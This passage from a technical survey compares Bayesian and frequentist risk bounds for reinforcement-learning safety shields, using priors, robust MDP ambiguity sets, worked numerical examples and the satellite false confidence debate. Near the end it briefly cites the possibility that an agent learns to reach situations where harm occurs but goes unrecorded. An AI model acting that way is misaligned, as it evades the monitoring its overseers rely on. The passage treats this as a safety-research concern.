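A second experiment used the game Pacman with a uniform prior and a 33% limit. One agent looked two steps ahead and failed in 77 of 311 episodes, while another looked three steps ahead and failed in 68 of 275. Both failure rates are about 25%, mostly because each run stopped as soon as the success rate passed 75%. An unshielded agent never won in 1,500 episodes.

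### Where the prior could come from

Designers rarely know the probability of a single transition well enough to choose a prior for it. Gerasimou and Zhao warn that both biased and uninformative priors can distort verification results, and they propose asking experts about the behaviour of the whole system instead. In their example, engineers of a fruit-picking robot know from 200 earlier missions that about 80% succeed and that a mission takes 4.75 seconds on average. A search program looks for priors over the transition probabilities that reproduce these figures as closely as possible, and later Bayesian updates can start from those priors.

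Different transition probabilities can produce the same success rate, which is a problem for a shield. A robot that often slips in harmless places may complete as many missions as one that seldom slips, but only near people. Records of near misses or of particular kinds of failure would narrow down the safety-relevant probabilities better than overall success rates.

### Bayesian safety methods of 2025 and 2026

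Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the Dirichlet posterior mainly to plan. Their program treats the agent's current posterior as part of the state, so a plan can include actions taken mainly to gain information. Planning this way takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut, which *EUBRL* (2025) calls the "mean MDP", is to plan as though the posterior mean were the true model and would never change.

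Hau and Abate add a simple safety check. If the learned model predicts that the chosen action will lead to an unsafe state in the next step with probability above a threshold, the agent takes the planner's second choice instead. As stated, the rule doesn't check the second choice. On a slippery 10-by-10 grid, the check reduced the average number of violations in 40 training episodes from 21.5 to 18.7 (13%). There was no reduction after the first ten episodes, where the average was 8.2 with the check and 8.1 without it. The check gave little protection, since the agent still failed in almost half of its training episodes. Most of these failures came early, when the model had the least data.

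A quantile can also be used in planning. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) replaces the expected future reward at every step with a quantile of its posterior distribution. The quantile starts low, which makes the agent cautious, and rises as data accumulate, especially for actions the agent has seldom tried. Like the falling C(n) of Mitta and colleagues, this relaxes caution to encourage exploration, but it can also favour an action because its future reward is uncertain. Song and colleagues distinguish their aim from safe exploration, since their method protects against poor decisions due to scarce data, not against actions that are dangerous in themselves.

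Taking a quantile at every step also gives a different result from taking the quantile of the total risk. Suppose a route has two dangerous steps, each with a uniform prior and 58 trials without a slip. The 95% quantile of each slip probability is just under 5%, and combining the two gives a risk of about 9.7%. The 95% quantile of the route's total risk is about 7.7%, because both slip probabilities are unlikely to be that high at once. A shield that takes quantiles step by step is therefore more cautious on such a route than its stated 95% level requires.

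Other recent methods require safety across many models instead of bounding a mean or quantile of the risk. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces the safety constraint in each of several sampled models, and *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) enforces it throughout a credible set.

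## How is a posterior turned into a set of models to guard against?

A posterior can also supply an ambiguity set, made up of models that together hold at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability. The program runs the same worst-case calculation on this set as it does for an interval MDP. With posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting upper bounds on risk hold for every policy at once. However, they are often several times higher than the risk the posterior implies.

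### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study what a policy should achieve when its designers have only a probability distribution over models. Their percentile criterion concerns the return, which is the total reward a policy can expect:

maximise y over all policies π and all levels y, subject to Pr( return of π in P ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ

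Here P is a model drawn from the posterior. The best y is a return that the policy reaches under all but a fraction δ of the posterior. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that setting δ = 0 would maximise the worst-case return, and setting δ = 50% would maximise the median return.

For safety, the violation probability V_π(P) of policy π in model P replaces the return, and the designers fix the level at p:

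Pr( V_π(P) ≤ p ) ≥ 1 − δ

The policy's risk, meaning its probability of violating the specification, must be at most p for models that together hold at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability. Equivalently, the 1 − δ quantile of the risk under the posterior must not exceed p.

Checking the criterion for one policy is easy, because a program can sample models and calculate the policy's risk in each. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, as Delage and Mannor proved, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In a known MDP, a program can choose the best action state by state, but under the percentile criterion the choices depend on each other. An action that is unsafe in 3% of the posterior does no harm if the rest of the route is already unsafe in those same models. If the rest of the route is unsafe in different models, the action may use up the share of the posterior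 in which the policy is allowed to be unsafe. The program therefore has to compare whole policies, and there are about a million of them for just ten states with four actions each.

According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor also found an approximate method whose loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(δN), where N is the number of trials of the least-tried action. This is little help to a shield, because N stays close to zero for an action the shield blocks.

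A robust MDP gives a conservative test instead. A policy meets the criterion if the ambiguity set contains 1 − δ of the posterior probability and the policy's worst-case risk within the set is at most p. Behzadian and colleagues prove the corresponding result for returns, and the set can have any shape.

The shape of the set affects how hard the worst case is to compute. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that, for general convex sets, even deciding whether one fixed policy's worst case is below a given level can be NP-hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating the worst case is also hard. Most methods therefore use rectangular sets, in which the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the rest.

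### A ball around the posterior mean

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build a rectangular set from a posterior. For each state and action, the program draws sample distributions over the next state (1,000 in their experiments) and averages them. It then measures how far each sample is from the average, using the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the transition probabilities and can be at most 2. The ambiguity set is a ball around the average with the smallest radius ψ for which

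Pr( distance from the average > ψ ) < δ / (SA)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. By the union bound, the balls together contain the whole model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. With that probability, according to their theorem, the robust calculation doesn't overstate the return of any policy. The same argument shows that it doesn't understate any policy's risk.

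The theorem assumes that the program draws enough samples to make the sampling error negligible. If a model has 1,000 state-action pairs and δ = 5%, each ball can leave out only 0.005% of the posterior. But a ball that reaches the most distant of 1,000 samples leaves out about 0.1% on average, so a model of this size needs far more than 1,000 samples.

Petrik and Russell compare their balls with frequentist ones of radius

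ψ = √( (2/n) × ln( SA × 2^S / δ ) )

where n is the number of trials of the action. The factor 2^S comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to every subset of next states. Because of it, the number of trials needed for a given radius grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. With three states, one action, ten trials and δ = 10%, the radius is 1.05, more than half the largest possible distance.

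In their tests, the Bayesian balls were much tighter than the Hoeffding balls when the prior was informative. With a uniform prior, they were only slightly better on RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which the agent swims against a current. Part of the advantage comes from comparing them with Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. The researchers also tightened the Hoeffding balls by treating every transition missing from the data as impossible, which a shield can't do because a missing transition may be the accident it is meant to prevent.

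A credible set can have a shape other than a ball. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) starts with a list of known types of threat at each location and removes those that the observations make implausible. The remaining types determine a rectangular ambiguity set, which shrinks during the mission.

### Why the set can be smaller

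An ambiguity set that holds 1 − δ of the posterior probability is sufficient for a safe bound, but not necessary. In the earlier example of the drone flying north, the 95% quantile of the risk after 100 trials was about 8%. An ambiguity set containing only one model with exactly that risk would give a valid 95% bound, even though the set has zero posterior probability.

By contrast, the smallest L1 ball that holds 95% of the posterior has a worst-case risk of roughly 13%. Most of its radius comes from uncertainty about the split between the gusty and calm cells, and that split hardly affects the risk. In the worst case, though, the whole radius goes toward moving probability from the calm cell to the building.

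Petrik and Russell explain that a credible set protects every policy and every value function (the expected future return from each state). Only the final policy and value function need protection. Their algorithm, RSVF, starts with a guess at the value function. For each state and action, it finds the posterior quantile of the expected next value and builds the smallest ball containing at least one model whose expected next value is that low. It then solves the robust MDP. If the balls don't protect the resulting value function, RSVF adds that function to its list of value functions and enlarges the balls. This may never finish, in which case the algorithm can fall back on credible balls where necessary.

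This shortcut relies on Bayesian reasoning. Once the data are known, the computed value function is fixed, and the posterior describes what remains uncertain. A frequentist guarantee treats the data as random, so errors in the data affect both the estimated probabilities and the value function. A bound that holds for a value function chosen in advance therefore may not hold for one computed from the same data.

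The smaller sets are enough for a shield that checks each action against the safest continuation, since that requires only one value function, V. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires larger sets, because the agent decides how to divide its budget among the next states and the bound has to hold for every division it might choose.

Petrik and Russell tested the methods on a single transition with five possible next states, with values from 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets and a confidence of 95%. The estimates from Hoeffding and credible balls never exceeded the true return. RSVF's estimates exceeded it about 5% of the time, which is the share allowed. They drew the true model from the prior, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong. On the full RiverSwim task, none of the robust methods overestimated the return in 100 datasets, which suggests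 that even RSVF's sets were larger than necessary.

### Changing the shape, or dropping the set

Behzadian and colleagues keep the credible set but change its shape. They prove that the guaranteed return falls short of the best possible percentile return by at most

1/(1 − γ) × the largest span of the set for any state and action

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The span is the largest difference in expected value between two distributions in the set. A set can therefore be large without doing harm, as long as it is narrow in the direction that affects the outcome.

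Their program first solves the MDP for the posterior mean. It then uses the resulting values to weight each next state in the distance measure, which narrows the set in the direction that affects the return, and resizes the set until it again holds 1 − δ of the posterior. The table shows how far the guaranteed return fell below the best return in the posterior-mean model, as a multiple of that best return, for L1 sets with δ = 5%.

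| Task | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Pest population | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Behzadian and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.8 times for Bayesian sets and 1.6 times for frequentist ones. The frequentist figures have a further weakness, because the theorems behind them require weights that don't depend on the data used to determine the sets' size, but the experiments used the same dataset to choose the weights and determine the size.

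The earlier *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) reports even larger gains from weighting on RiverSwim. At 95% confidence, weighting raised the guaranteed return of the Bayesian L1 set from 2,278 to 21,591, but raised that of the Hoeffding L1 set only from 490 to 655. A weighted Hoeffding set that limits the largest single difference between probabilities reached 7,156.

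Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that credible sets are a poor route to the percentile criterion. They show that, with enough data, any credible set must extend further than necessary in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

√( 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom ) / ( 1 − α quantile of the standard normal distribution )

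where α is the share of the posterior that the set may leave out. With α = 5%, the factor is 2.5 for ten possible next states and 6.7 for a hundred. Since the width of a set shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, making up for a factor of 6.7 takes about 45 times as much data. The problem is smaller for a drone that can reach only a few neighbouring cells.

In their alternative, the program takes a cautious quantile of the expected next value at every state and action directly from posterior samples, without building a set. If each quantile leaves out δ/S of the posterior, the result is a valid bound for any given policy with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. A shield relies on its bounds for all the actions it allows, so it would have to divide δ among all state-action pairs for the bounds to all hold at once.

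Both groups illustrate their methods with an action that has three outcomes. Two give a reward of 0.25 and the third gives a reward of −1, and the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1. Lobo and colleagues report that, at 80% confidence, the credible ball guarantees a return of only 0.025, because it includes models in which the bad outcome has a probability of 18%. They report 0.17 for the direct quantile. Behzadian and colleagues report −0.06 for equal weights and 0.16 for optimised ones. The exact quantile is 0.153, which corresponds to a 7.7% probability of the bad outcome, so the reported values of 0.17 and 0.16 are slightly too optimistic, probably because of sampling error.

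In the main experiments, Lobo and colleagues measured the return that each policy reached in 95% of the test models. On the inventory task, their method scored 458, compared with 370 for the equal-weight L1 ball and 454 for the optimised one. On the larger pest-control task, the scores were −4,577, −6,013 and −5,408, in the same order. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the results show how well each method optimises the criterion but don't test whether the posterior is right.

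### Ten states in a row

Now suppose a route crosses ten states in sequence. In each, the agent either moves on or slips into an unsafe state. Every slip probability has its own uniform prior, the agent has crossed each state 99 times without a slip, and p and δ are both 5%. The table gives several bounds on the risk of the whole crossing, and the number of safe crossings each bound would need to reach 5%.

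| Bound | Risk after 99 safe crossings | Safe crossings needed for p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson on complete crossings | 3.0% | 59 |
| Posterior mean | 9.5% | 194 |
| 95% posterior quantile | 14.5% | 306 |
| Each state at its own 95% quantile | 25.9% | 584 |
| Rectangular set, δ split ten ways | 41.1% | 1,032 |

The posterior mean of each slip probability is 1/101, so the mean risk of the crossing is 1 − (100/101)¹⁰, or 9.5%. The 95% quantile is higher, at 14.5%, because it allows for uncertainty about the slip probabilities.

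The rectangular set gives each state a tenth of δ. The upper limit for each slip probability is then 1 − 0.005^(1/100), or 5.2%, and the worst model in the set has all ten at that limit, which gives a risk of 41.1%. The union bound causes little of the excess, because the ten posteriors are independent and the set therefore holds 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, of the posterior, almost exactly the intended share. As on the earlier route with two dangerous steps, the excess comes from assuming that every state is as bad as the set allows. The posterior probability that the risk exceeds 41.1% is about one in ten trillion.

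Leaving δ undivided would reduce the bound to 25.9%, which is still above the quantile, but this isn't safe in general. Suppose each of the ten states independently has a 4% posterior probability of always being fatal and is otherwise harmless. The 95% quantile of every slip probability is then zero, yet there is a 34% probability that at least one state is fatal.

Better-shaped sets don't help here because each state has only two possible outcomes. Credible balls, RSVF, weighted distances and the quantiles of Lobo and colleagues all give the same upper limit of 5.2% per state. A frequentist set has the same problem, since ten separate Clopper-Pearson bounds give 41.4%.

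The gap between 14.5% and 3.0% comes instead from the prior. A posterior mean of 1/101 matches the rate of one slip in 101 trials, so the ten priors together add ten imaginary slips to a record that contains none. Before any data, ten uniform priors imply an average success probability of 0.5¹⁰ for the whole crossing, or an expected failure rate of 99.9%, even though each prior seems neutral for a single state. The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the corridor. With twenty cells instead of ten, the posterior mean risk after 99 safe crossings rises from 9.5% to 18%.

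A single uniform prior on the risk of the complete crossing removes this effect and gives a 95% quantile of 3.0%, the same as Clopper-Pearson. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this kind of posterior, treating each run as a success or failure and calculating how much of the posterior lies above the required success probability. Like any test of complete runs, this assesses only the policy that produced them. Separate posteriors for each state also let a shield evaluate routes that the agent has never taken.

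Priors that link the states can keep that advantage. If the designers assume that all ten states share one slip probability, the data amount to 990 safe trials of a single unknown, and a uniform prior again gives a 95% quantile of 3.0% for the crossing. If the assumption is wrong, the pooled estimate can miss one dangerous state among nine safe ones.

### Sets that link the states

Ambiguity sets can link states too. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that such links arise naturally when transition probabilities share parameters, as they would if one wind affected the whole map, or when a confidence region covers all the probabilities jointly. For any single policy, the ideal linked set contains all models in which the policy's risk is at or below its posterior quantile. In the ten-state example, the worst-case risk in that set is exactly 14.5%. But the program needs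 the quantile before it can build the set, and each policy needs a different set.

Other designs restrict the set somewhat to make computation easier. An s-rectangular set links the actions within a state but keeps the states separate, so it wouldn't change the result for the ten-state route. An r-rectangular set describes all transitions through a few shared factors.

*Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) studies a model called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", which limits how many states may deviate from their estimated values. If at most three of the ten states may reach the 5.2% limit and the rest stay at their posterior means, the worst-case risk of the crossing falls from 41.1% to 20.4%. This set contains less than half of the posterior probability, because more than three states usually lie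 above their means. Even so, the posterior probability that the crossing's risk is at most 20.4% is 99.9%. The limit of three doesn't guarantee this by itself, so the designers would have to check it by sampling models from the posterior.

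## What does each guarantee promise about the true environment?

A confidence set and a credible set may contain the same models and still justify different claims about the true environment. The frequentist guarantee is that, across the datasets the true environment could have produced, the method would give a set containing that environment at least a stated fraction of the time. The Bayesian guarantee is a probability that the true environment is in this particular set, given the prior and the observed dataset.

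### The two guarantees in symbols

Let D be the data, P the environment's transition probabilities, and Safe(D, P) the statement that every policy allowed by the shield built from D has a violation probability of at most p in P. The guarantees are then:

Frequentist: for every P in the assumed class, Pr( Safe(D, P) | P ) ≥ 1 − δ

Bayesian: for every dataset D, Pr( Safe(D, P) | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

Petrik and Russell point out that the dataset is random in a frequentist guarantee, whereas the environment is random in a Bayesian one. The frequentist guarantee averages over the datasets that might have been collected, but it must hold for every environment in the class, even the least favourable. The Bayesian guarantee holds for the dataset that was actually collected, but it averages over environments, weighted by the prior and the data.

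Suppose a company builds many shields for environments whose frequencies match the prior. Either guarantee then implies that at least 1 − δ of the shields are safe. The frequentist guarantee also implies this for the shields that face any one environment, and the Bayesian guarantee also implies it for the shields built from any one dataset.

The frequentist guarantee suits an authority that approves shields from many manufacturers, because nobody has to agree on a prior. If 1,000 manufacturers each use δ = 5%, on average at most 50 of the shields rest on a confidence set that misses the true environment, whatever the environments are like. An operator with one drone and one set of flight records wants to know the probability that this drone is safe, given those records. Only the Bayesian guarantee gives that probability, and it can also use what engineers already knew about similar drones.

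### What a confidence level leaves open

Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, a paper on close passes between objects in orbit, that coverage describes many hypothetical repetitions, not whether one particular region contains the truth. For an extreme example, suppose a program ignores the data and rolls a twenty-sided die. It outputs the empty set if it rolls a 1 and the set of all possible models otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 95%, yet anyone who sees the output knows for certain whether it contains the true model. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021) likewise distinguishes coverage from the confidence a person may have in the observed interval, and finds that correct coverage alone doesn't guarantee that confidence.

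Sensible procedures have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose there are 10,000 actions like the one in the slip example, of which 9,900 have a 6% slip probability and 100 never cause a slip. The shield tests each action 59 times and allows it if there are no slips. An action with a 6% risk passes with probability 0.94⁵⁹, or 2.6%, which is well within the 5% error budget. But the shield still allows about 257 dangerous actions along with the 100 harmless ones, so 72% of the actions it allows exceed the threshold.

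The guarantee still holds, because it limits only the share of dangerous actions that the shield allows. It sets no limit on how many of the allowed actions are dangerous. A Bayesian shield whose prior matched these proportions would require 122 slip-free trials, after which at most 5% of the allowed actions would be dangerous. If nearly all the actions were harmless, it would need far fewer than 59 trials. But designers seldom know these proportions, and the benefit depends on estimating them roughly correctly.

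### When the prior decides

In the slip example, a prior that is slightly too optimistic can break the frequentist guarantee. The table compares three beta priors with the Clopper-Pearson bound, with p = 5% and δ = 5% for all shields. The last column shows how often a check at the stated number of trials would wrongly allow an action whose true slip probability is just above 5%.

| Rule | Prior weight on q above 5% | Slip-free trials needed | Wrongly allowed |
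|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | no prior | 59 | 4.8% |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 58 | 5.1% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 38% | 40 | 12.9% |
| Beta(1, 59) | 4.8% | 0 | 100% |

With the Beta(1, 19) prior, the shield's error rate at the threshold is more than twice δ, even though the prior looks reasonably cautious, with a mean of 5% and more than a third of its weight on unsafe values. The shield wrongly allows the action only 4.1% of the time on average over the unsafe values, weighted by the prior, because most of that weight is on values well above 5%, where 40 trials without a slip are unlikely (at q = 10%, the probability is 1.5%). The true environment may have a value just above the threshold, where the error rate is much higher than this average.

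With the Beta(1, 59) prior, the shield allows the action before anyone has tried it. Data can correct this, but that may require an accident. If the first slip comes within 33 trials, the posterior probability that q exceeds 5% rises above 5% and the shield blocks the action. If the first slip comes later, the shield continues to allow the action.

Designers can end up with such priors unintentionally. If an action has m possible next states and the designers give them a uniform Dirichlet prior, the implied prior on the probability of reaching any one of them is Beta(1, m − 1). Beta(1, 19) corresponds to 20 possible next states and Beta(1, 59) to 60. With 100, the prior gives a 99.4% probability that any one named state, such as the cell with the building, has a transition probability below 5%. If that cell were the only danger, a shield using the 95% quantile would allow the action before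 any trials, while a shield based on a confidence set would block it.

A flat prior over many outcomes therefore encodes a strong assumption about each one. In the earlier ten-state route, flat priors exaggerated the danger instead. In Mitta and colleagues' bridge experiments, the choice of prior strongly affected the number of accidents.

A Bayesian guarantee is weakest when the prior excludes the true environment. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive upper limits on the probability of harm from a posterior over theories of the world. The agent's guard looks for a plausible but pessimistic theory by maximising the product of a theory's posterior weight and the harm it predicts. With enough independent data, the limit is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but only if the true theory has nonzero prior weight.

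If the prior gives the true environment no weight, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth among those the prior includes. If the designers are certain that the slip probability q is at most 4%, but it is really 10%, the posterior converges to 4%, and the shield still allows the action after a thousand slips. Giving the truth even a tiny weight is much better than giving it none. If the prior gives one part in a million to q = 20% and the rest to q = 1%, five or six slips in the first 25 or so trials are enough to raise the weight on 20% to about 5%.

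Both guarantees fail if the designers' assumptions about possible transitions exclude the true MDP. The frequentist guarantee applies equally to every MDP those assumptions allow, but a Bayesian guarantee can give poor protection in an MDP to which the prior assigns low but nonzero probability.

### Where the two agree

For one slip probability, a suitable prior gives the Bayesian bound frequentist coverage as well. After k slips in n trials, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit with error budget δ is Beta⁻¹(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k). This is also the posterior quantile under a very pessimistic prior with beta parameters 1 and 0. The prior is improper because its density, 1/(1 − q), has infinite total weight near q = 1, but the posterior is proper after the first trial without a slip. Compared with this prior, the uniform prior adds one imaginary slip-free trial, which accounts for the difference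 between 59 and 58.

With plenty of data, the choice of prior matters less. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem covers models with a fixed, finite number of parameters whose probabilities vary smoothly with those parameters. It assumes that the true model belongs to the family, that the true parameters are not on the edge of the allowed range, and that the prior has a positive, continuous density around them. As independent data accumulate, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution. For a slip probability, this distribution is centred on the observed frequency and has variance

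q(1 − q) / n

which is also the variance of the observed frequency over repeated datasets. Credible intervals therefore become approximate confidence intervals. After 10,000 trials, a shield with the Beta(1, 19) prior would wrongly allow an action with q just above 5% in no more than about 5.5% of runs, compared with 12.9% after 40 trials.

For a rare event, the expected number of slips has to be large, and n alone is a poor guide to that. Suppose the threshold p is tightened to 0.05%, and one shield uses the uniform prior while a second uses Beta(0.1, 1), which concentrates near zero but still gives a 53% probability that q exceeds p. After n trials without a slip, the 95% quantile is about 3/n for the first shield and 0.58/n for the second, so the first needs 5,989 trials to allow the action and the second needs about 1,160. If the true risk is just above p, the probability of 1,160 trials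 without a slip is 56%, so the second shield wrongly allows the action more often than not.

Making p even stricter would raise both numbers of trials by the same factor and hardly change the 56%. However long a slip-free record is, the two quantiles differ by a factor of about five. Only slips could bring that ratio closer to one, and slips are the accidents the shield is supposed to prevent. If slips are impossible, q lies on the edge of its range and the theorem doesn't apply.

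The two guarantees take even longer to agree in large models, because each action needs enough trials of its own. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, warn against relying on the Bernstein-von Mises theorem in small samples, and one of their examples shows that even 100 observations can be too few. They estimate the ratio of two means, 0.1 and 0.01, from 100 measurements of each with a standard deviation of 1. In more than 80% of simulated datasets, the posterior assigns a probability of 5% or less to the range from 6 to 14, which contains the true ratio of 10.

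### Satellites and the false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that every posterior of the usual continuous kind is open to such failures. Their main example is a close pass between two satellites. Operators estimate the paths from noisy tracking data, and the satellites collide if they come closer than R, their combined radius. In the simplest case, the error in the estimated distance is normal with standard deviation S in each of two directions, and the prior is flat over all positions. The posterior probability of a collision is then highest when the estimate points to a direct hit, where it equals

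1 − exp( −R² / (2S²) )

If S is ten times R, the computed collision probability is at most 0.5%. Whatever the tracking data show, the analyst will compute a probability of at least 99.5% that the satellites will miss each other, even when they are on a collision course. Worse tracking raises that minimum. Researchers call this probability dilution, and it is common because satellites are metres across, while tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

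Even a low alarm threshold misses collisions when the error is large. Balch and colleagues examined a NASA group's threshold, which marked any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. They calculated that it catches 91.2% of head-on collisions when the error S is ten times the combined radius R, 64.8% when S is twenty times R, and none once S exceeds about 34 times R. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, it catches none once the error exceeds about 170 metres.

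The false confidence theorem generalises the example. For any true parameter value, and any degree of belief and frequency below 100%, there is a false statement to which the posterior assigns at least that much belief in at least that share of datasets. The proof uses the statement that the parameter lies outside a region around its true value, with the region so small that the posterior rarely gives it much probability. If a slip probability q is exactly 6%, the statement "q is not between 5.9999% and 6.0001%" is false, but almost any posterior will assign it a probability near 100%.

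Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1, so poor data that lower the first raise the second. A confidence region can support neither, because it supports a statement only if the statement holds throughout the region. It supports a false statement with probability at most δ. They recommend an evasive manoeuvre whenever the confidence regions for the two satellites overlap, with an allowance for the satellites' size. With regions of four standard deviations, this limits the probability of a collision to 0.227%, provided the errors are normal and unbiased. A shield follows the same rule if it blocks an action unless the action's whole risk interval lies below p.

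### Replies to the theorem

Some Bayesians don't see this as a flaw. Commenters on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* reply that satellites are small, space is large and collisions are rare, so anyone without useful tracking data should think a collision unlikely. One compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole, since before the shot everyone would have been almost sure the bullet would land outside it.

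The dispute is about which encounters to average over. If encounters occur as often as the prior assumes, about one in 200 of those with a computed collision probability of 0.5% ends in a collision, so the Bayesian figure is right. But among encounters that are on a collision course, the same method always reports at least a 99.5% probability of safety. An operator who wants to know how many collisions a policy will miss needs this second fact, and the first is no substitute for it.

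The Bayesian reply also needs a prior that resembles real encounters. Carpenter and colleagues call a prior that is flat over all of space unrealistic. They suggest limiting the prior to the region that operators screen for close passes, or estimating it from past encounters. When they tried estimating it, they got surprisingly small distances, which may come from numerical problems. Limiting the prior changes the result little once tracking has narrowed the position, so it doesn't fix dilution.

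For decisions, they prefer to test whether a collision is still compatible with the data, using the distance between the objects, which *Space Oddity?* (2021) also proposes as the quantity of interest. They simulated 10,000 position estimates for a direct hit, with an error of 100 metres and a combined radius of 10 metres. In 2% of cases, the computed collision probability was below one in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing an encounter. Anyone who took that threshold for the chance of missing a collision would underestimate it by a factor of 200. The alternative test also has a drawback. Days before an encounter, it often can't rule out a collision, and an operator who always acted on it could face hundreds of false alarms a year. A shield has a similar drawback when it blocks harmless actions for lack of data.

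Gelman (2015), a Bayesian statistician, accepts that flat priors often produce overconfident conclusions, but wants to improve priors rather than use fewer of them. In Gelman's example, a survey seemed to show that attractive parents have more daughters. A flat prior gave a 90% probability that the effect was real, while a prior based on earlier research, which had found only tiny differences in sex ratios, gave about 60%. A shield's prior could similarly be based on evidence about slips in comparable machines. This would help with the 100 next states above, but it wouldn't provide a confidence set's guarantee, which covers every environment in the class.

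Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, offer a frequentist replacement for the posterior. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but its one-sided limits have correct coverage. They simulated satellites at a distance of 1.99, where a distance below 2.00 means a collision. As the noise grew, the Bayesian posterior put more probability on safety. The confidence distribution put more than 95% on safety in only about 5% of the datasets. With an observed distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, it put 22% on a collision, while the Bayesian posterior put just under 5% there. The Bayesian probability of collision is lower because a flat prior over a plane gives more weight to large distances, since a ring of a given thickness has more area when its radius is larger.

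Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, answer that this works only for one-sided questions. When the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) disputes that the theorem applies here, because this confidence distribution puts positive probability on a distance of exactly zero, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. The dispute matters little for a shield, because checking whether a risk is at most p is a one-sided question. The shield still needs a valid bound on that risk, though, and can't simply derive one from separate distributions for each transition.

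Carmichael and Williams concede that a badly judged statement is a problem only if the statement matters. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) partly identifies which statements are affected. For normally distributed data and a flat prior, the posterior tends to give too much probability to a false statement if the values that contradict it form a convex region with a curved boundary and the true value lies on that boundary. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The positions that mean a collision form a disc, which is such a region, so the posterior gives too much probability to the statement that there will be no collision.

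Whether the posterior tends to overrate a shield's safety or its danger depends on how accidents happen. If an accident requires two slips in a row, its probability is q₁ × q₂, and the unsafe combinations form a convex region. The posterior then tends to overrate safety, as with the satellites. If either slip alone causes an accident, the safe combinations form the convex region, and the posterior tends to overrate danger. With slip counts, the normal approximation needs a lot of data, and by then the effect is small. In small samples, the prior may matter more. Still, the comparison suggests extra care with systems that depend on a backup.

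### Assumptions behind both guarantees

Neither δ nor a posterior probability accounts for errors in the assumptions that both approaches share, such as the assumption that transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose an action has caused 10 slips in 1,000 trials, and then a worn rotor raises its slip probability from 1% to 10%. A shield that pools all the data would allow the action for roughly 500 more trials, with about 50 slips, before its 95% upper limit on the slip probability rose above 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound and the uniform prior give almost the same result here because both treat the slip probability as fixed across all the trials.

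Both guarantees also assume that the recorded state includes everything that affects the next state. Suppose the state leaves out the wind, and the drone slips 10% of the time on windy days but never on calm ones. After 59 trials in calm weather, either shield will allow the action on windy days too. Balch and colleagues raise the same concern about satellites, where an unnoticed bias in the tracking data would invalidate the confidence regions.

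Finally, the data must correctly record which outcomes were unsafe. If a sensor misses half of all collisions, a 5% upper limit on the rate of recorded collisions corresponds to a 10% limit on the rate of actual collisions. Bengio and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that an agent learns to reach situations where harm occurs but is not recorded. The errors are then no longer random, because the agent's choices determine which accidents go unrecorded.

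## Can a posterior bound the true risk throughout a learning run?

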